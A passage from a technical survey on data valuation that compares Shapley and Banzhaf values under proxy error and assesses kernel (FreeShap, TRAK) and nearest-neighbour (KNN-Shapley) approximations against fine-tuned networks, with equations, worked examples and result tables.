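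so the standard deviation is about $2s/n$. Nearly all of it comes from four subsets: the empty set, example $i$ alone, the full data set, and the full data set without $i$. Each has a weight of $1/n$, while the weight of any one medium-sized subset is tiny. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $s = 0.01$, the typical error is 0.00002, a twentieth of the average value. A leave-one-out value compares only two utilities, so its typical error would be 0.014.

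The errors cancel this much only if each value is computed from the utilities of all subsets. With $T$ sampled orders, independent errors add an error of about $s\sqrt{2/T}$ to each value, on top of ordinary sampling error. For 100 orders this is 0.0014, again larger than the average value. This probably helps explain why the Shapley rankings in *Data Banzhaf* changed so much between runs, since retraining noise is different in every run.

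A large error doesn't change the order of the contributors' values if all subsets share it. If the proxy scores every non-empty subset 0.10 too low, for example, each of $n$ values falls by $0.10/n$. An error that depends only on the size of the subset doesn't change the order either, such as when a proxy does especially badly with little data. But payments based on each contributor's share can still change. In the two-contributor example, a shared error of −0.10 lowers the values from 0.16 and 0.14 to 0.11 and 0.09, which raises contributor 1's share from 53% to 55%.

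Errors are dangerous when they depend on whether particular examples are present. Suppose that, whatever else is in the subset, the proxy undervalues each of 25 of the 1,000 examples by 0.0004 and overvalues each of another 25 by the same amount. The Shapley values then have the same errors. If all 50 examples have the average value of 0.0004, the first 25 appear worthless and the other 25 appear twice as valuable as they are. Yet the utility error is never above 0.01, and it is zero on the full data set, where the two groups cancel out, so comparing the accuracy of the two fully trained models would not reveal the problem.

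The table compares these patterns for 1,000 examples with an average value of 0.0004.

| Utility error of the proxy | Resulting error in the values | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 too high on every non-empty subset | 0.00001 for every example | None |
| Independent on each subset, standard deviation 0.01 | About 0.00002 | Swaps examples with nearly equal values |
| Tied to 50 examples, at most 0.01 | 0.0004 for those 50 | Misplaces those 50 |
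| 0.01 too high with one example, 0.01 too low without it | 0.02 for that example | Can move it to the top |

Theorems that guarantee small errors usually assume that the errors are well spread. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) gives a worst-case bound for an adversary who distributes a fixed amount of error over the subsets, and shows that the average error in the Shapley values is small if the utility error is spread fairly evenly. *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning* (2021) trains a model to predict the utility of subsets that nobody has trained on. If predictions replace real utilities in a fraction $\gamma$ of the sampled orders, the expected extra error is at most $\gamma c n$, where $c$ comes from assuming that the errors are smoothly distributed. For this bound to vanish as the data set's size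 $n$ grows, $c$ must shrink faster than $1/n$.

There is no obvious reason to expect a proxy with a different design to meet these assumptions. If it cannot learn from a certain kind of image, it will undervalue those images in every subset. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork* describes a similar bias in models that include interactions only among small groups of players when the real interactions involve larger groups. Stronger guarantees require results about a particular proxy, such as kernel theory for very wide networks or a theorem about small learning rates in random-feature models.

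### Do Banzhaf values tolerate proxy error better?

The Banzhaf value is an alternative to the Shapley value that gives every subset the same weight:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\big[U(S\cup\{i\}) - U(S)\big]$$

With two contributors, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value. With many, medium-sized subsets carry most of the total weight because there are far more of them. Banzhaf values are also linear in the utility, but they don't generally sum to the total gain, which is a drawback for dividing revenue.

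*Data Banzhaf* proposes Banzhaf values because they tolerate noisy utilities, and it measures that tolerance with a safety margin. Suppose that, at every subset size, adding data point $i$ instead of $j$ gives a utility at least $\tau$ higher on average. The safety margin is the smallest change to the utilities that can reverse the order of the values of such a pair. Size here means the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes over all $2^n$ subsets. The last column of the table converts the margin to a root-mean-square (RMS) error per subset.

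| Value | Safety margin | Margin for 20 contributors | Equivalent RMS error per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $\tau$ | $\tau$ | $0.001\tau$ |
| Shapley | about $\tau(n-1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $13\tau$ | $0.013\tau$ |
| Banzhaf | $\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$ | $512\tau$ | $0.5\tau$ |

The Banzhaf value has the largest possible margin among semivalues, the family of weighted averages to which all three belong. An adversary can reverse a Shapley ranking by making small changes to the scores of the few subsets with large weights, such as those with only one example. The Banzhaf value avoids this problem because it weights all subsets equally.

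The theorem holds whatever the source of the error, so it also covers proxy error. If the RMS utility error over all subsets is below $\tau/2$, the pair's Banzhaf order is guaranteed not to change. But the advantage of Banzhaf over Shapley values depends on how we measure the error. If we instead assume that the error on every subset is at most $e$, the same condition, $e < \tau/2$, guarantees the order under all three values, because each difference between two examples is an average of terms that can be off by at most $2e$.

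Switching from Shapley to Banzhaf values makes no difference when a proxy consistently gives an example 0.0004 too little credit. The example's marginal contribution is too low by 0.0004 in every subset, so any weighted average of these contributions is too low by the same amount. Errors mostly average out if they are independent across subsets, with standard deviation $s$ in each subset's value. With 20 contributors and exact computation, the remaining error has a standard deviation of $s/512$ in a Banzhaf value and about $s/10$ in a Shapley value.

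The experiments in *Data Banzhaf* concern retraining noise. For the CIFAR-10 images whose Shapley rankings had a correlation of 0.038 between runs, the Banzhaf rankings had a correlation of 0.856. But Banzhaf values are not the most stable choice for every kind of noise. Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, study versions in which each example enters a subset with probability $w$ instead of one half. They model the noise on a subset as a product of one random factor per example, with variance $\sigma_{11}$ if the example is absent, $\sigma_{22}$ if it is present, and covariance $\sigma_{12}$ between the two. When $\sigma_{12}$ is smaller than both variances, the most robust choice is

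$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_{11}-\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_{11}+\sigma_{22}-2\sigma_{12}}$$

If the variances are equal, $w^*$ is one half, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. If $\sigma_{22}$ is three times $\sigma_{11}$ and the covariance is zero, $w^*$ is one quarter, which puts more weight on smaller subsets. In Li and Yu's experiments with real training noise, the best $w$ varied from one data set to another.

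*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on systematic differences. It changes the score from accuracy to F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. This comparison doesn't use a proxy model, but it changes utilities systematically, as a proxy might. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the rankings under the two scores, averaged over five estimates, for data sets with 100 training examples.

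| Data set | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Banzhaf rankings changed less on seven of the eight data sets, sometimes by a wide margin. Tamine and colleagues explain this by comparing the examples' marginal contributions under the two scores at each subset size. On Titanic, the scores agreed best at intermediate sizes, which Banzhaf values weight most heavily. On Breast, they agreed at every size, so the choice of value hardly mattered. The formula behind this explanation assumes that marginal contributions at different subset sizes are uncorrelated across examples.

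By the same reasoning, Banzhaf values should suit a proxy that agrees best with the target on subsets of about half the data. A pruned copy of the full model may not be such a proxy, because it starts from weights trained on all the data. On the 20-contributor image task, Lin and colleagues found that replacing retraining with the pruned proxy lowered the LDS on half-size subsets from 0.71 to 0.61 for Shapley values and from 0.37 to 0.23 for Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf values therefore showed no extra tolerance for the proxy's error. Their low score of 0.37 with real retraining probably reflects sampling error, since exact Banzhaf values give the best additive fit to the utilities of all subsets.

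## How closely do kernel values follow those of a fine-tuned network?

FreeShap avoids training runs by replacing a network's training with a formula, kernel regression on the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). Theory shows that the two give the same predictions for infinitely wide networks. Real networks have finite width and change during training in ways the formula leaves out, so only a comparison with real fine-tuning can show how closely FreeShap's values match those of a fine-tuned network.

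### From a network to a kernel

The proxy starts from fixed weights $\theta_0$, usually those of a pretrained network. Near these weights, the network's output on an input $x$ is approximately linear in the weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ shows how strongly each weight affects the output on $x$. The eNTK is the inner product of two such gradients:

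$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top\,\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

A small training step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$ in proportion to $K(x,x')$. Two inputs are similar in this sense if training on one also changes the network's output on the other.

Gradient descent on the linear model moves the weights only along the gradients of the training examples. After training on a subset $S$, the total change in the weights is therefore a sum of these gradients with some coefficients $a_i$, and the output on $x$ has changed by $\sum_i a_i K(x,x_i)$. If training continues until the squared error is zero, the outputs on $S$ equal the labels $y_S$. This determines the coefficients, and the trained model is

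$$f_S(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + K(x,S)\,K(S,S)^{-1}\,\big[y_S - f(S;\theta_0)\big]$$

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) describes this as a kernel method with an offset, because it learns only the difference between the labels and the network's initial outputs. Wang and colleagues leave the offset out of FreeShap and predict with $K(x,S)\,K(S,S)^{-1}\,y_S$.

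The omission can matter when the subset is small. Suppose a pretrained network correctly outputs −0.5 on a negative film review and 0.5 on a positive one. The two reviews have a similarity of 0.1, and the positive one has a similarity of 1 with itself. After training on the positive review alone, the formula with the offset gives $-0.5 + 0.1 \times (1 - 0.5) = -0.45$ for the negative review, which is still correct. FreeShap's formula leaves out both pretrained outputs, so its prediction depends only on the barely related positive review, and it gives $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, which is wrong.

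### One matrix for every subset

The kernel depends on the inputs and on $\theta_0$, but not on which examples are in the training set. Suppose examples A and B have labels 1 and −1, and each has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.6 with the other. Their similarities with a test input are 0.80 and 0.96. These numbers are enough to "train" on every subset with FreeShap's formula.

| Training set | Calculation | Output on the test input |
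|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 × 1 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.96 × (−1) | −0.96 |
| A and B | 0.80 × 2.5 + 0.96 × (−2.5) | −0.40 |

The coefficients 2.5 and −2.5 come from inverting the two-by-two matrix of similarities between A and B. With A or B alone, the calculation uses only the corresponding row and column of that matrix.

Valuing 500 examples with 200 random orders means evaluating 100,000 subsets, and FreeShap avoids a separate fine-tuning run for each. Once it has the kernel matrix, the remaining matrix algebra can run on an ordinary processor. When an example joins a subset, Wang and colleagues update the previous matrix inverse instead of recomputing it, which reduces the average computation per subset from order $n^3$ to order $n^2$.

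FreeShap also simplifies the kernel by using the gradients of a single class's output for all classes. A classifier has one output per class, so the full matrix compares every pair of examples for every pair of classes. In one trial on SST-2, the film-review data set, the simplified kernel's values had a correlation of 0.71 with those from real fine-tuning, compared with 0.69 for a separate kernel per class, so the simplification appears harmless there.

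### When does training stay close to the linear model?

The theory began with *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), which proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. The kernel of a finite-width network changes during training.

Chizat and colleagues showed that width is only one way to get this behaviour, which they called lazy training: the loss falls a long way while the weights barely move. For squared error, they give a sufficient condition:

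$$\|f(\theta_0) - y\| \cdot \frac{\|D^2 f(\theta_0)\|}{\|D f(\theta_0)\|^2} \ll 1$$

Here $f(\theta_0)$ stands for the outputs on all the data, and $Df$ and $D^2f$ are their first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Training is lazy if the initial error is small, or if the outputs change strongly with the weights but have little curvature. Multiplying the outputs by a large constant, with the initial outputs set to zero, also makes training lazy at any network width.

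Chizat and colleagues trained wide image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from random weights, both normally and with outputs scaled up so far that the networks behaved linearly (the "lazy" regime). A VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with normal training and 61.7% in the lazy regime, and a ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of the gap comes from difficult optimisation, since the lazy networks reached training accuracies of only 61.0% and 55.0%. Even so, a fixed kernel from random weights is a poor proxy for these networks, which learn useful features of images during training.

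Feature learning also affects which examples get credit. An example may help a network learn a feature that improves its predictions on inputs that looked unrelated at first. A fixed kernel cannot capture that contribution, so it would consistently undervalue the example.

Fine-tuning is a more favourable case because the network has already learned many features. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to pretrained networks and proved that fine-tuning approaches kernel behaviour as width grows, provided that an infinitely wide pretrained network could already solve the task from its prompt. Such a prompt turns classification into filling in a blank. For example, a review might be followed by "It was" and a missing word, with "great" and "terrible" as the options.

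Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a text model with 125 million parameters, on 14 language tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per class. The eNTK reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 tasks. Eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour, which also required the linearised model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel to change by less than a set amount. These hand-chosen thresholds are loose, since a linearised model that misses 40% of the improvement would pass.

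The kernel matched fine-tuning much more closely with a prompt. On tasks where it was within 3 percentage points of fine-tuning with a prompt, it could be up to 16 points behind without one. It also failed on TREC, a question-sorting task where the prompt was only a colon, reaching 56.0% with 16 examples per class, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. Training settings can matter too. The kernel solved AG News, a news-topic task, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser did not behave like a kernel. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the best-performing learning rate was too high for the linear approximation.

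Later measurements also show that fine-tuning is only partly linear. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network. They measured the distance between the network's outputs and those of its linearised version, then added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights.

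| Data set | Penalty strength | Distance between outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | None | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | None | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 brought the model closer to its linear version with almost no loss of accuracy. A developer who plans to use kernel values could therefore change the fine-tuning to suit the proxy. But the distance between the model and its linear version never came near zero, and on SST-2 some weaker penalties made it larger than it was with no penalty.

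On a larger model, *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) compares kernels before and after fine-tuning LLaMA 3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions. These kernels cover single layers and text positions, so they are not the full eNTK. All 20 had an alignment above 0.95 with their original versions, and the median was 0.98. Nearly all the change came in the first pass through the data. This suggests that much of the original similarity structure survives. But if alignment is the usual cosine between two matrices, matrices with a score of 0.98 can still differ by about 20% of their size, even after rescaling. The paper treats the kernel as a predictive model of fine-tuning, not as an exact description.

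### FreeShap compared with real fine-tuning

For each of four data sets, Wang and colleagues drew 500 training examples and estimated Shapley values by repeatedly fine-tuning BERT, a text model with 12 layers, using 200 random orders of the examples. They compared these values with FreeShap's on 50 of the 500 examples and repeated the experiment three times. MR, like SST-2, contains film reviews. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in RTE whether one sentence implies another.

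They also tested G-Shapley, a method from Ghorbani and Zou that trains the network itself, but for only one epoch (one pass through the data) instead of the ten used in the reference runs.

| Data set | FreeShap, Pearson | FreeShap, Spearman | G-Shapley, Pearson | G-Shapley, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| MR | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| MRPC | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
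| RTE | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

FreeShap, the kernel method, came closer to full fine-tuning than G-Shapley did on every data set. The advantage is clearest on RTE, where the Pearson correlations varied by about 0.04 between trials. On MR, they varied by 0.15 for FreeShap and 0.22 for G-Shapley, so three trials are too few to estimate the size of the difference reliably. FreeShap also did better than G-Shapley on every data set with 1,000 training examples.

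Several choices in the experiment probably made the network easier for the kernel to approximate. Wang and colleagues froze the first eight layers of BERT and trained only the last four, which limits how much the features can change. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and didn't shuffle the data. Both choices reduce random variation between retraining runs. The correlations therefore apply to a restricted form of fine-tuning, and a network with every layer trained could differ more from its kernel.

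The kernel did not exactly match the optimiser used in the reference runs, Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient. According to Malladi and colleagues, the early steps of Adam correspond to a different kernel that uses the signs of gradients. Wang and colleagues tried both kernels in one trial per data set, and the standard one generally agreed better with real fine-tuning. This may be because their training lasted too long for a theory of early steps to apply.

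### What the correlations mean for one example

A Pearson correlation of 0.70 means that a straight-line fit on FreeShap's values explains about half of the variance in the reference values ($0.70^2 = 0.49$). If the two sets of values are jointly normal, we can also calculate how often someone relying on the kernel values would be wrong about particular examples. The first results column uses the Spearman correlations, and the second uses the Pearson correlations.

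| Data set | Pairs of examples in the same order | Chance that an example one standard deviation above average on the kernel is below average in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 71% | 16% |
| MR | 68% | 24% |
| MRPC | 77% | 6% |
| RTE | 76% | 11% |

On SST-2, FreeShap orders nearly three pairs in ten differently from the reference, compared with half for random guessing. That may be good enough for finding a group of better-than-average examples, but it is weak support for telling one contributor that their review is worth more than another's.

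Some of these disagreements come from sampling error in the reference. Suppose two runs of the reference with different random orders had a correlation of 0.80. Each would then have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.80} \approx 0.89$ with the exact values, so even a perfect proxy would score only 0.89. A measured correlation of 0.70 would correspond to about 0.78 without the reference's sampling error. Repeating the reference with new orders would show the actual maximum. But if FreeShap and the reference used the same random orders, they would share some sampling error, which could inflate their correlation.

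The number of valued examples also limits precision. With 50 examples, a correlation of 0.70 from a single trial has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.82. Three trials narrow the interval, but the ranking of the four data sets remains uncertain.

Wang and colleagues tested FreeShap on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters in the main experiments) by removing data, selecting data and finding mislabelled examples. They had no Shapley values from real fine-tuning to compare with FreeShap's. The tests they ran depend mostly on the examples with the highest or lowest values, so they don't show whether the correlations measured on BERT also hold for a model more than 50 times larger.

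### Why matching predictions is not enough

Checking whether the kernel predicts as well as the fine-tuned network on the full data set is much easier than comparing their values, but the results on these four data sets suggest that it is a poor guide to how closely the values match. With 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent, Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel was within 1 point of fine-tuning on SST-2 and MR, 2.4 points behind on RTE and 3.6 behind on MRPC. But FreeShap's correlations are higher on RTE and MRPC, where the kernel predicted less well, than on SST-2 and MR.

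The two experiments used different models and amounts of data, so the comparison is rough. A plausible explanation is that when fine-tuning has little to add, the kernel can easily match the fine-tuned network's accuracy, but the values of individual examples are small and sampling error affects them more. RoBERTa already did well on SST-2 and MR before fine-tuning, but was close to guessing on MRPC and RTE.

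Shin, Rho and Kang (2026), in *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, study approximations that speed up FreeShap by replacing its kernel matrix with a simpler one. They prove that, in one construction, the simpler kernel very probably gives exactly the same predictions on the full data set as the original, yet some examples' Shapley values have large relative errors. This can happen because Shapley values depend on predictions from every subset of the data, and the full data set is only one of those subsets.

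Agreement between the kernels themselves does give a guarantee. If $K$ and $L$ are two kernel matrices for $n$ training examples, Shin and colleagues show that no Shapley value differs by more than

$$C\,\frac{1+\log n}{n}\,\|K-L\|$$

where $\|K-L\|$ is the largest factor by which the difference matrix can stretch a vector, and $C$ depends on the regularisation and the size of the kernel's entries. The general bound of $2e$, from the largest utility error $e$, does not shrink as the data set grows. This one contains a factor of nearly $1/n$, which suits values that also shrink as the data set grows. The theorem assumes squared error as the score, a fixed matrix of similarities between test and training examples, and regularisation that grows with the subset.

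This bound compares two kernels, so it does not cover replacing fine-tuning with a kernel. When features change during training, each subset produces its own kernel, so there is no single matrix $L$ for the formula. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues bound the gap between a fine-tuned network and its linear version, but their bound grows with training time. Bounding Shapley values with it would also require applying it to every subset.

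In experiments with BERT on 2,000 MR examples, Shin and colleagues compared two ways to simplify the kernel. One keeps its largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, and the other, the Nyström method, rebuilds the matrix from a sample of its columns. Both gave similar prediction errors, but the eigenvalue method's values were closer to FreeShap's. That method made data selection up to 22 times faster across the models and data sets they tried. The values were compared with those from the full kernel, so any error is in addition to FreeShap's own. The selection and removal tests also measured the accuracy of a kernel model, so they show that the shortcut preserves FreeShap's usefulness for kernel regression but don't show that it does so for the fine-tuned network.

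### Kernels at the trained weights

FreeShap computes gradients at the pretrained weights. TRAK uses the same linear approximation but computes gradients at the end of training, so its kernel includes features that the network learned from the data.

A kernel computed at the trained weights uses gradients that already reflect the examples whose removal we want to study. This should matter little if we remove a few examples from a large data set, because the remaining data would probably produce similar features. It could matter more for Shapley values, which also cover very small subsets that might never have produced those features. A kernel computed at the pretrained weights avoids this problem, but it misses all feature learning during fine-tuning.

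Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, use the trained-weight kernel to measure something else: how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without certain training examples. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction a normal distribution instead of a single number. For a test input $x_*$ and training set $A$, the variance is

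$$v(A) = K(x_*,x_*) - K(x_*,A)\,\big[K(A,A)+\sigma^2 I\big]^{-1}K(A,x_*)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the labels. The information lost by removing a subset $S$ from the full data $D$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{v(D\setminus S)}{v(D)}$$

In the earlier example with A and B, suppose the test input has a similarity of 1 with itself and $\sigma^2 = 1$. Removing A loses 0.16 units of information and removing B loses 0.27, but removing both loses 0.46, slightly more than the sum of the separate losses. The measure therefore includes joint effects that adding up individual scores would miss.

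Neither formula uses the labels. Flipping A's label would leave its score unchanged, even if A then harmed the model. These values therefore can't replace Shapley values based on accuracy, which are negative for harmful examples. They are better suited to finding the training data that a prediction relies on.

Tailor and colleagues tested this by removing the highest-scoring training examples from the same class as a test input, retraining the network, and checking whether it then misclassified that input. On CIFAR-10, their methods and TRAK performed almost equally well. On RTE with BERT, an influence-function method was usually better after few removals, and the information measures did about as well after more.

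They also planted a small pattern in some CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images wrong labels, so that the network learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. The information-loss score ranked all 50 relevant training images in its top 50 for each test image, while TRAK found fewer than 1% of them. But a simple comparison of embeddings found 98.5%, so this test doesn't show that the kernel was necessary.

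The results were less one-sided when the scores were used to choose 500 images for retraining the network. A related score, which measures how much information a subset provides on its own, led to 35.3% test accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random images and 15.7% for TRAK. Much of TRAK's deficit came from choosing too many images of some classes. The information-loss score, which had done very well on the planted pattern, was much weaker here.

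## What do values from a nearest-neighbour classifier on embeddings say about a neural network?

Kernel regression uses the target network's gradients. KNN-Shapley uses much less information, namely the training labels and the ranking of training examples by their distance from each test input in an embedding space. This makes exact Shapley values practical to compute for millions of examples, but they are exact only for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a neural network may use the same data very differently.

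### The recursion

*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) derives the values for one test input at a time. Here, a training example is "right" if it has the test input's true label and "wrong" otherwise, so a correctly labelled image of a dog is wrong for a test image of a fish. The utility of a subset is the number of right examples among the subset's $K$ nearest examples to the test input, divided by $K$.

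Number the $N$ training examples from nearest to farthest, and let $r_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. If $K$ is no larger than $N$, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_N = \frac{r_N}{N}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{r_i - r_{i+1}}{\max(K, i)}$$

The second formula compares two examples that are next to each other in the order. Adding $i$ to a subset instead of $i+1$ changes the utility only if the subset contains fewer than $K$ of the $i-1$ examples nearer than both, and the change is then $(r_i - r_{i+1})/K$. Shapley values weight all subset sizes equally, so the subset is equally likely to contain any number of these nearer examples from 0 to $i-1$. The chance that it contains fewer than $K$ is $\min(K,i)/i$, and multiplying this by the change in utility gives the formula.

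The only slow step is sorting the training examples by distance. A single pass from farthest to nearest then gives every value. With several test inputs, each training example's final value is its average over them. Jia and colleagues needed 0.78 seconds per test image for CIFAR-10's 60,000 images, and 203 seconds for ten million Flickr photos.

Suppose $K = 1$ and the four training examples, from nearest to farthest, have labels that are right, wrong, right and right. The farthest example gets a value of 1/4 = 0.25. The third has the same label, so it also gets 0.25. The second gets 0.25 − 1/2 = −0.25, and the nearest gets −0.25 + 1 = 0.75. Another embedding might swap the two nearest examples.

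| Example | Original position | Original value | Position after the swap | Value after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 |
| B (wrong) | 2 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.75 |
| C (right) | 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 |
| D (right) | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 |

The swap lowers the values of A and B by 0.50 each, although the data and the target network are unchanged. The values now sum to 0 instead of 1 because the nearest-neighbour classifier misclassifies the test input. A neural network trained on the four examples might classify it correctly in either case.

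### What nearest neighbours leave out

For any one test input, KNN-Shapley never gives a negative value to a training example with the same label, or a positive value to one with a different label. If an example with the same label enters the $K$ nearest, it fills an empty place or replaces another example, and neither lowers the utility. Likewise, adding an example with a different label never raises the utility. A picture of a dog therefore can't get a positive value for helping to recognise a fish.

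Neural networks do learn from such contrasts. Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of Inception v3, an image classifier, to tell dogs from fish. By their influence estimates, some of the most helpful training images for recognising one test fish were of dogs that the network represented very differently from that fish.

KNN-Shapley also gives the same value to neighbouring examples with the same label, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. C and D both get 0.25 even if D is ten times as far away.

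The embedding is fixed before the valuation starts, so no example gets credit for the features it helps a network learn. Jia and colleagues propose taking the embedding from the target network's last hidden layer and choosing $K$ so that the nearest-neighbour classifier performs about as well as the network. This embedding matches the target's representation of the data most closely, but the network has already learned from every example. Leaving an example out of a subset therefore doesn't remove its effect on the features used to compare the others. Wu and colleagues therefore require an embedding trained on a different data set, which avoids this problem but may represent the data differently from the target.

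Distant examples pose another problem, since they have little influence on a nearest-neighbour prediction but can shift the weights of a neural network. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, bound the error from ignoring them. Suppose each distant example $u$ changes a nearby example's marginal contribution by at most $\ell_u$, and these changes at most add up. Ignoring all distant examples then changes the nearby example's Shapley value by at most

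$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_u \ell_u$$

The factor of one half appears because $u$ joins before the nearby example in half of all random orders. In experiments with weighted nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines, decision trees and graph networks, values computed without the distant examples stayed faithful to the full ones. But this depends on the model's architecture and isn't guaranteed for every model.

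Ranking an image generator's training data by embedding similarity alone has a related weakness because, as *GUDA* (2026) notes, similarity does not capture the effect of removing data. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) predicts that effect better using embeddings tuned for the purpose.

### Direct comparisons with another model's values

Very few studies compare KNN-Shapley with another model's Shapley values. Jia and colleagues did so for logistic regression on Iris, a small set of flower measurements, and found that the two were correlated. They also showed that nearest-neighbour classifiers can be about as accurate as logistic regression on embeddings from deep networks. On CIFAR-10, for example, the nearest-neighbour classifiers reached 80% to 83% accuracy, depending on $K$, and logistic regression reached 87%. But the kernel results in the previous section suggest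 that similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar values.

Wu and colleagues report a more relevant test in an appendix. They valued 1,000 training images of handwritten digits for a neural network with three hidden layers. Some of these images were adversarial examples, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier. The utility was performance on 100 other adversarial examples. They estimated the network's Shapley values with an algorithm that has a provable error bound, then computed KNN-Shapley on embeddings from the penultimate layer.

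The rank correlation between KNN-Shapley values and the network's own values was 0.08. If the two sets of values are jointly normal, KNN-Shapley orders about 53% of pairs the same way as the network's values, compared with 50% for guessing.

This result may understate how well KNN-Shapley does in easier settings. G-Shapley, the one-epoch method from the FreeShap experiments, had a rank correlation of only 0.024 here, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 on BERT. The adversarial examples may have made this task unusually hard for any approximation, or the reference values may have been noisy. Wu and colleagues don't report how closely two runs of the reference agree, so we can't tell how high a perfect proxy would have scored.

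They also sorted the examples by their true values, divided them into 100 groups, and correlated the groups' average true values with their average KNN-Shapley values. The correlation rose to 0.22, which they interpret as better agreement at a coarser level. But averaging ten examples per group cancels much of the unrelated variation in the KNN-Shapley values. By my calculation for normally distributed values, this averaging alone would raise a correlation of 0.08 to about 0.25, so the grouped result is not evidence of closer agreement.

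### Success on practical tasks

In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues test whether the values are useful. They compare KNN-Shapley with random selection, leave-one-out values from retraining, leave-one-out values for the nearest-neighbour classifier, G-Shapley, and TMC-Shapley, which is Ghorbani and Zou's retraining method with shortened orders. The table describes one experiment for each task.

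| Task | Experiment | Result for KNN-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong labels | Convolutional network on clothing images, 10% of labels flipped | Better than all other methods |
| Removing watermarks (examples planted to prove who owns a model) | Logistic regression on 10,000 digits, 10% watermarks | Best, using each example's highest score on any validation image instead of its average |
| Summarising a data set | Small neural network on census records | Slightly behind TMC-Shapley and G-Shapley, but accuracy stayed high with half the data removed |
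| Acquiring new data | Digits, some with added noise | Accuracy rose fastest |
| Adapting to another data set | Logistic regression on two digit collections | Best in both directions |

In the adaptation task, they valued 1,000 images from one collection by how much each image helped on the other, kept only those with positive values, and retrained the classifier. The next table gives the retrained classifier's accuracy on the other collection.

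| Values used for selection | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (all data) | 31.7% | 23.4% |
| Leave-one-out, retraining | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Leave-one-out, nearest neighbours | 37.4% | 24.5% |
| TMC-Shapley | 44.9% | 29.6% |
| KNN-Shapley | 47.0% | 29.8% |

KNN-Shapley did better here than TMC-Shapley, which estimates the target's own values. A proxy that reproduced those estimates exactly would have done only as well as TMC-Shapley, so the higher accuracy can't be evidence of a closer match. KNN-Shapley has no sampling error, which may have helped, and comparing each image with its neighbours may be a good way to find images that resemble the other collection.

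KNN-Shapley is well suited to finding wrong labels because an example with a flipped label usually has neighbours with a different label, so its label is wrong for most of the test inputs near it. This works regardless of which network someone trains later.

It also explains why Wu and colleagues got almost the same results when they repeated these experiments with embeddings from five pretrained image networks. In the four-example case above, B has the lowest value under both embeddings, so it would be flagged first with either, even though its value is three times as negative under one as under the other. That difference would matter to someone paying contributors according to these values.

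How well the values select training data is not a reliable test of their accuracy either. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* explains that picking the examples with the highest Shapley values may work no better than picking at random, even if the values are correct, because the top examples could be near-duplicates or all come from one class.

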